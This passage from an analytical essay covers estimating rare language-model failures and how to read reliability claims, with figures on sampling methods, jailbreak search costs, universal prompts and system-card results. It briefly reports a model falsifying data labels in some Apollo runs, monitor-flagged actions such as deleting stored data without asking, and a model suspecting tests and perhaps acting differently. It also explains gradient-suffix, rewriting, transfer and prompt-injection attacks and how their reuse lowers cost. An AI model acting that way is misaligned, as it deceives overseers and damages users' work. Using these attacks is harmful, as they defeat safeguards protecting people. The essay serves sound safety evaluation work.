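Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search for inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random instead gives an estimate of 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77). In principle, the same reasoning could reveal a failure hidden behind a cryptographic check. But it requires knowing which quantities can be treated as random, which is easy for a hash function and hard for a trained network.

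Developers could also use an estimate to remove failures. If the estimate is a smooth function of the model's weights, they can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. An estimate based on activations might let developers reduce the probability of failures that no search has found. Wu and Hilton propose this but don't test it.

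### Splitting a rare event into stages

Another approach replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Suppose a failure requires passing ten levels in turn, and a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next. The probability of failure is then 0.1^10, or 10^(−10). A tester can start with 1,000 samples, keep the 100 or so that pass the first level, copy them until there are 1,000 again, vary the copies at random, and repeat the process for each remaining level. Ten stages take about 10,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would need about 10 billion to see one failure.

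Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to Wu and Hilton's benchmark in July 2026. Text is awkward to vary gradually, so they worked with the model's final activations. They scored each activation by how far the target's logit was above the highest other logit, which makes a score of zero or more a failure. If L1, L2 and so on are rising thresholds that end at zero, then

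Pr[score ≥ 0] = Pr[score ≥ L1] × Pr[score ≥ L2, given score ≥ L1] × …

The method began with 2,000 activations. At each stage, it set the threshold so that about 40 percent survived, and copied the survivors to restore the original number. It moved every copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that took a copy below the threshold. At this survival rate, estimating a probability of 10^(−9) takes about 23 stages.

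The method takes much longer than one would expect from the number of samples, because of the random steps. It took 300 to 400 times as long as recombining activations, and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

### Scoring the estimates

Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The loss divides by the estimate, so it is undefined when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gave estimates of zero. To deal with this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula, ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. They left out each target in turn when fitting the formula, but they still needed the true probabilities of the other targets, which a developer facing an unknown risk wouldn't have.

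The replacement loss is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from the true probability p to the estimate e.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates that are too low or too high by the same factor are penalised about equally, and larger values penalise underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the loss that Wu and Hilton used. Parulekar and Liu also weight the results so that the rarest targets count about as much as the others. The table gives their average losses for unadjusted estimates at α = 1.5.

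| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Stages | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling performed best in 2024 but now ranks last. Much of this drop is due to estimates of zero, whose penalty depends on the choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the earlier code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results.

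With α = 2, the loss penalizes underestimates severely, so recombining activations, which tends to give estimates that are too high, beats the staged method on all three models. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

The staged method's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. At a true probability of 10^(−9), 4.3 billion runs produce only about four events, so the answer treated as known has a relative error of about 48 percent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the noisiest answers, the staged method no longer beat recombination on every model.

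A more serious problem is that the method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and that distribution may be wrong where failures occur. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, the default distribution gave an estimate at least a thousand times too low for one target, while a bell curve, which has thinner tails, did so for 11. Some of the sampled activations may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

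### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

When a chatbot chooses tokens partly at random, failures can be rare even among its answers to a single prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how rare by applying a staged method to the text as the model writes it. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished answers, copies those in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts each answer's weight so that the estimate stays correct on average.

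The test used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries. The best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. It grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations at first and by a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end.

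Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report much larger gains from importance sampling. They modify a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample answers from the copy and weight each answer by its probability under the original model. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events that depend on particular tokens appearing and have probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7). The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights.

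The main difficulty is that training can concentrate the copy on the failures that are easiest to produce, so that it rarely produces others that are common in the original model. The observed weights may then look stable while the estimate is far too low. Yang and colleagues penalise changes that move the copy too far from the original, but they note that this can't recover kinds of failure that the training signal misses.

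The same problem appears if someone broadens the definition of failure after collecting the answers. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing answers. The staged method's estimates stayed close to the new true value of 2.9 in 10,000, but two methods aimed at the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of many queries will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a much smaller test, using each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even if every answer in the test was harmless, because they distinguish a query with a one in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour from one with a one in a billion chance.

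They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. According to extreme-value theory, the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. The score that only one query in n exceeds then rises in a straight line with log n, once n is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

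Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 chess questions, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the straight-line rule it shrinks by another third for every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 questions is about 10^(−2.7), or one in 460. For the worst of 100,000 it is one in 60, even if all 1,000 answers in the test were harmless.

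In the main experiments, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects about which chatbots should withhold information. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the same models without post-training. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

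| Forecast for larger sets of queries | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a fixed elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The tail method's forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, but its average error was 1.7, so many of the remaining forecasts must have missed by several powers of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The tail method's forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

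Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be computed without sampling answers, but a chatbot could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts of the worst query covered sets at most 900 times as large as the test set, and the forecasts of the chance of any failure covered up to 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because that is only moderately farther on a logarithmic scale. No experiment has checked this, and Biroli's results on repeated attacks show that later data can depart from a line fitted to early data.

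### When a failure found by search informs the estimate

Each of these estimates applies to a particular source of inputs: strings of independent tokens, answers to one prompt, or queries that a language model wrote on request. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and don't study attackers who adapt to the model.

An estimate of the failure probability for one source of inputs can carry over to a similar source. If no input is more than K times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the probability of failure is at most K times as high. For example, if ordinary users start asking some questions ten times as often, a failure probability of 10^(−10) can rise to at most 10^(−9). But an attacker may send the same suffix every time, even though its probability in ordinary use is 10^(−60). K is then at least 10^60, so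 the bound is useless.

If a search finds a failure on an isolated string, it shows only that the probability of failure in ordinary use is at least the probability of that string, which might be 10^(−60). Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching among the wrong kinds of input.

The result of a search is more informative if it leads to a class of inputs whose frequency someone can measure. Suppose a search shows that the cooking assistant answers half of all chess questions that mention a school project. If the operator's records contain one such question in every 10 million messages, the natural probability of failure is at least 5 × 10^(−8). Wallace and colleagues found such a class, because some of their triggers were negative pronouns, which people use all the time.

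A search can also provide an estimate if the tester knows how likely the search was to produce each input. Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding failures can be used for importance sampling if the weights can be computed. Their random walk meets this condition, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient in its usual form doesn't, because it keeps the best swap at each step and nobody knows how probable its final suffix was. Even with correct weights, the estimate will usually be too low if the search rarely reaches some common type of failure. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the natural probability of failure is small.

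Wu and Hilton suggest covering inputs that an attacker might choose by estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure under a distribution wide enough to include every possible input. A nonzero probability would mean that at least one input causes a failure. But under uniform sampling of 20-token suffixes, a single failing suffix adds only about 10^(−90) to the probability, while the benchmark with known answers goes down only to 10^(−9). Even an exact estimate wouldn't determine how long an attacker would have to search. In the earlier example, two models each fail on no more than about one suffix in 10^30, but an attacker needed about 640 tries for one and more than 10^30 for the other.

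## What a reliability claim covers once someone searches for failures

Suppose the makers of the cooking assistant publish three claims about its rule against discussing chess. The first is that it breaks the rule in response to fewer than one in 10,000 messages from ordinary users. The second is that changing any single token in one particular prompt doesn't make it break the rule. The third is that a $1,000 search found no suffix that makes it break the rule. All three can be true even if a certain 20-token suffix gets the assistant to discuss chess every time.

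The statements are examples of three kinds of reliability claim: a failure rate under a named input distribution, a proof that no failure exists in a defined set, and a level of effort below which a search found no failure. Each can be accurate and still mislead a reader who mistakes it for another.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

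p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, in the sense that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

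OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra took the next turn in each task with simulated tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3, which includes actions such as deleting stored data without asking, and none at level 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader plan against what people intended. By the rule of three, the rate of level 4 flags is below about one in 18,000.

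This is a bound on flags, not on the actions themselves. If the monitor would catch only half of such actions, the bound on the actions is one in 9,000. OpenAI notes that level 4 has come up only in false alarms and in artificial cases made to check the monitor, so we can't measure how many real cases it misses. In 9.6 percent of the tasks, the model's written reasoning also showed that it suspected a test, and it may act differently in real use.

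The bound also applies only to the inputs tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 other runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and the model falsified no labels. From those 20,000 runs alone, a tester would put the rate below 0.015 percent, less than a tenth of the 0.17 percent observed without the explanation.

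An attacker looks for changes to the prompt that have a much larger effect. The rule of three assumes that the next input comes from the same distribution as the tested ones, but an input chosen by an attacker doesn't. It can have a probability of failure close to 1 even if p, the failure rate across the tested distribution, is tiny. Running more trials from ordinary use, or making tail forecasts from them, doesn't test that input. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

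### Reuse and correlated failures

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Accidental failures are often roughly independent, since one user's odd message doesn't make the next user's message odd. But once someone finds a universal suffix, anyone can copy it, so one discovery can cause thousands of failures.

Suppose the cooking assistant receives a billion messages a day. Each week there is a 1 percent chance that somebody finds and publishes a universal suffix, which then causes 10,000 failures before the operator blocks it. The average is then 100 failures a week, or one in 70 million messages. But there is a 77 percent chance that nobody publishes a suffix for half a year. The operator would then have seen 182 billion messages without a failure and might conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below one in 61 billion, when the true average is more than 800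 times higher than that.

Counting messages is a mistake because the independent events are weeks. The operator has observed 26 trials, which show only that the weekly chance of a discovery is below about 11 percent.

Reuse also makes each failure cheaper, because the cost of the search is spread over every failure the suffix causes. A $10,000 search costs $1,000 per failure if the suffix works ten times and $1 if it works 10,000 times, plus the cost of sending each prompt. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' universal search needed at most 6.4 million model evaluations, the same as 25 separate searches for single requests. If the suffix then works 1,000 times, that is at most 6,400 evaluations per failure, compared with 256,000 for a separate search.

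### Proofs about a defined set

A proof that no input in a set causes a failure holds regardless of which inputs people are likely to send, so an attacker who stays within the set can't succeed, however long they search. But the sets developers can check are small compared with the range of inputs an attacker can try.

The simplest way to prove that no input makes the assistant fail is to try every input. Suppose the assistant's makers start from one chess question with one 20-token suffix and want to check every suffix that differs from the original suffix in a few positions. The table is based on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a rate of 256,000 evaluations an hour, which is roughly what one fast processor could manage with a model of seven billion weights.

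| Tokens changed | Suffixes to check | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 2 | 195 billion | 87 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10^16 | 17 million years |
| All 20 | 10^90 | more than 10^80 years |

A mathematical argument could avoid this by setting a limit on the model's output for whole groups of inputs at once. It would still apply only to the specified set of inputs, which here excludes a suffix with 21 tokens. It would also need a definition of failure precise enough for a proof, which Redwood Research didn't have even for injuries in stories.

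Cryptographers usually prove claims about attackers instead of inputs. They accept that an input which breaks the system exists, and prove that no attacker with realistic computing power can find it, provided that some mathematical problem is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave such a proof for their undetectable backdoor. OpenAI makes neither kind of claim for its chatbots. It writes in its system card that some universal prompts that defeat the safeguards likely exist for any model based on deep learning.

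### Computation as a measure of attack cost

Without a proof, a developer can report how much effort a search took. *Risk Under Pressure*, a June 2026 study, measures this effort as the total number of arithmetic operations in an attack, including those run by any helper model and the judge.

The results are risk-compute curves, which plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far against the average computation used per request. The main summary number is the computation at which this share reaches one half. The researchers compared three kinds of attack on 200 requests from HarmBench: Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a language model that repeatedly rewrites the request, and a fixed set of simple templates. The table gives results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request.

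| Attack | Cost of reaching 50%, 0.5 billion weights | Cost of reaching 50%, 7 billion weights | Increase | Success on the larger model within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 73% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 97% |
| Simple templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 94% |

The gradient attack takes about 20 times as much compute on the larger model, mostly because that model has about 15 times as many weights, which makes each evaluation take about 15 times as much compute. The number of evaluations needed rose by only about a third, so the 20-fold increase overstates how much harder the larger model is to attack. The other two attacks run the target far less often, and part of their compute goes to the judge, which uses the same amount whatever the size of the target.

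A transfer test shows how an attacker can avoid most of the computation a direct search requires. Suffixes found on one model worked on 15 percent of requests to another, Qwen3-8B, though extra computation on the source model soon stopped helping. The study's description of the models lists the source as Tulu3-8B-DPO, which has eight billion weights, but its results list Qwen2.5-0.5B. The source was probably Qwen2.5-0.5B. The transferred attack achieved almost five times as much success per operation as a direct search on Tulu3-8B-DPO, although it worked on far fewer requests (15 percent against 52 percent). That is possible only if the source took much less computation to run.

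The most important limitation is that every attack stopped after ten steps. With 128 candidates per step, the gradient search tried at most 1,280 suffixes per request, half a percent of the number in Zou and colleagues' searches. If an attack hadn't succeeded on half of the requests by then, the study lists its cost as infinite, which means only that ten steps weren't enough. The cost of the gradient search for Qwen3-4B is listed as infinite, yet rewriting succeeded on 98 percent of requests to that model within the same limit.

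The judge may also have made the attacks seem to need less computation than they do. The newer study reported that the gradient search succeeded on 99 percent of requests to the smallest model. Tan and colleagues measured only 62.6 percent on the same model, although they allowed far more evaluations. The newer study used a small open model as its judge and checked an answer after every step, so the judge had up to ten chances per request to mistake a failed attack for a success.

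How hard a model is to break with one attack can be a poor guide to how hard it is to break with another. On a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, the success rate of rewriting fell from 98 to 75 percent, but that of the gradient search rose from 36 to 67 percent. The researchers suggest that the model had trained on natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient search produces.

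### Published search costs

When a search finds a failure, we know that the easiest attack takes no more effort than that search did. Finding nothing tells us less, because another method might succeed with far less effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences with searches adapted to each one. Their success rates were above 90 percent against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The original tests had used fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose searches that weren't adapted to the defence.

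The best-known figures for complete commercial systems are the hours of expert work an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its experts found universal prompts for every system they tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. The two times aren't fully comparable, because the 10 minutes went into finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours went into developing a new one. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone had already spent discovering the public weakness, which is unknown, so they show how quickly an attack can be reused.

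OpenAI has instead published how long it spent testing, including about 5,000 hours for GPT-5, according to SC Media, and 200,000 processor-hours for part of the automated testing of GPT-6 Astra. These totals don't show how long it takes to find a failure. The automated searches on GPT-6 Astra found failures, which OpenAI then fixed, but the first could have appeared at any point in the 200,000 processor-hours.

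*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, reports that automated tests found universal prompts for two of four leading models at an estimated cost of under $300 each, and found none for the other two below $14,000. A prompt counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Because such a prompt can be reused, one that cost $14,000 to find and worked 1,000 times would cost $14 per failure.

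FAR.AI points out that the result does not prove the models are safe. The figures are for an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and expert adjustments increased the number of universal prompts about tenfold for some models.

### The wording of current claims

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before GPT-6 Astra was released, stated that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under the company's safety framework. Readers can't test this overall judgement without knowing what evidence would have changed it. The system card makes more specific claims.

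One kind of reliability claim is a refusal rate against a fixed set of attacks. On a collection of adversarial prompts about computer security, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts to defeat earlier models, and a low score for the predecessor was therefore likely. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train GPT-6 Astra, which makes the new model's score more informative.

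Other results depend on the number of attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that the model reads while working. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for the model's predecessor. Stating the number of attempts keeps readers from mistaking the success rate of a single attempt for the success rate of a persistent attacker.

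OpenAI aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find a universal prompt, but gives no figure. Four private companies tested the safeguards and found no prompt that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The card's account of these tests doesn't include the hours spent, so a reader can't tell how long a search the safeguards withstood.

### The case for ordinary failure rates

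For accidental harm, the failure rate in ordinary use is the right measure because it shows what people experience. A developer who cuts wrong medical answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 has helped many users, even if a search program could still find failures. One could argue that this rate should also be the main measure for deliberate failures, since people hardly ever type gibberish suffixes by accident and a filter can reject them.

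Early evidence suggested that filters worked well. Jain and colleagues, whose perplexity filters caught nearly all the gibberish suffixes, also searched for suffixes that combined likely text with a low loss, but they had difficulty achieving both. As they gave more weight to likely text, the attack soon did worse than the request with no suffix. At the largest weight that left the attack effective, only about 20 percent of the suffixes got past a filter that checks ten tokens at a time.

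The false alarms are harder to accept. If one prompt in a million is an attack, a filter that rejects 6 percent of ordinary instructions raises about 60,000 false alarms for each attack. A service with a billion prompts a day would wrongly reject 60 million. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest sending suspicious prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them. This is more practical, but the decision then depends on another safeguard.

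A stronger objection is that attackers don't need gibberish. In *Risk Under Pressure*, rewriting requests in natural language reached a 50 percent success rate on the larger Qwen2.5 model with about a tenth of the computation that the gradient search needed. Even a perfect gibberish filter would have blocked only the gradient attack. The failures that contractors found in Redwood's story filter within half an hour were also in readable English.

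Whether ordinary failures matter most depends on how many attacks a system receives. If a share q of prompts are attacks, attacks succeed with probability a, and other prompts fail with probability p, then

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × p + q × a.

Attacks cause about 99 percent of all failures when p is one in a billion, q is one in a million and a is 10 percent. Ordinary use causes most failures only if q × a is smaller than p. A developer can measure q today, but q may rise once people learn that attacks work.

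A developer could include attacks in the named input distribution, but would first have to know what they look like. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management for advanced AI has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

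### What one universal failure refutes

In computer security, a single working attack is often enough to reject a defence. Nasr and colleagues apply this standard to language models and argue that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive search defeats it. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it lasts. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't think this applies to a defence that can be broken in a few days on rented processors.

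Their argument is stronger when a failure can be reused. A failure that takes a day to find may be a tolerable risk if it works only once, but if it works on most requests, everyone who copies it gets access to whatever the safeguards were protecting.

However, a counterexample disproves only claims that rule it out. One universal suffix disproves the claim that the cooking assistant never discusses chess, but not the claim that it does so in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary messages, or that finding the suffix took seven hours. Nearly every system would also fail this standard. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal prompt for every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not distinguish a system that takes 10 minutes to break from one that takes seven hours.

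Developers can also repair a failure after somebody finds it. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from the UK AI Security Institute during one round of testing, and used them to fix its products and further train its classifiers. For GPT-6 Astra, it reran the universal prompts and other attacks from earlier testing to check that they still failed. It also keeps a team on call around the clock to deal with new attacks.

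Quick repairs limit M, the number of times an attacker can use a discovery. Suppose a universal prompt costs $14,000 to find and people use it 100 times a day. If the developer blocks it after three days, it will have worked 300 times, at about $47 per failure. If it keeps working for a year, each failure costs about 38 cents. After each repair, the attacker has to pay for another search, although a small variation of the old prompt may get around the repair.

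Monitoring can also interrupt a search for failures on the live service, because OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. Such restrictions do little against suffixes found on another model.

A developer can repair a failure only after someone notices it, and an attacker who keeps a prompt private and uses it sparingly may go unnoticed for a long time. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls for better channels for outside researchers to report what they find. A developer cannot repair copies of a model after releasing its weights, because it no longer controls them.

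### Higher search costs as a goal

If developers can't remove every failure, they can try to make failures harder to find. *Risk Under Pressure* says the defender should raise the minimum resources an attack requires far enough to deter realistic attackers. Banks similarly choose safes by how long they resist a burglar with certain tools. In 2023, Jain and colleagues made a related proposal to limit the number of model evaluations an attacker can use. Limiting how much of the text an attacker can change makes little sense for chatbots, because the attack doesn't need to look innocent.

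Making systems harder to break can be useful even if every system eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. During this delay, which it calls an adaptation buffer, defenders can use the same ability and governments can prepare.

The increase has to be large in absolute terms, though. The 20-fold rise in *Risk Under Pressure* brings the total to 400 trillion operations, which take about four seconds on a processor that performs 10^14 operations a second, compared with 0.2 seconds for the smaller model. Few attackers would give up over that difference. Seven hours of expert work is a more serious obstacle, particularly for someone without the expertise, but C/M still falls with every reuse.

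An attacker will also look for the weakest safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* mentions a model that took experts about five hours to defeat on requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A single figure for the whole model would hide this difference. Attackers can choose between models too. If two systems can give the same dangerous help and one costs $14,000 to defeat while the other costs $58, the first system's safeguards protect very little, because an attacker can use the second.

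The cost of finding a failure also falls over time. An unchanged model's failure region stays the same, but search methods improve, computation gets cheaper and people publish what they have found. A claim that no search costing less than $14,000 succeeded therefore needs a date and a description of the search, and someone has to repeat the test with newer methods.

The length of the adaptation buffer depends partly on open models, which their developers can't protect. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and found that users could cheaply remove an open model's refusals. If that gap persists, even a closed model whose safeguards nobody ever defeats would delay access to a dangerous ability by less than a year, unless developers of open models keep the ability out during training. The Institute reports early evidence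 that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can do this, but it is still unclear how well this works in practice.
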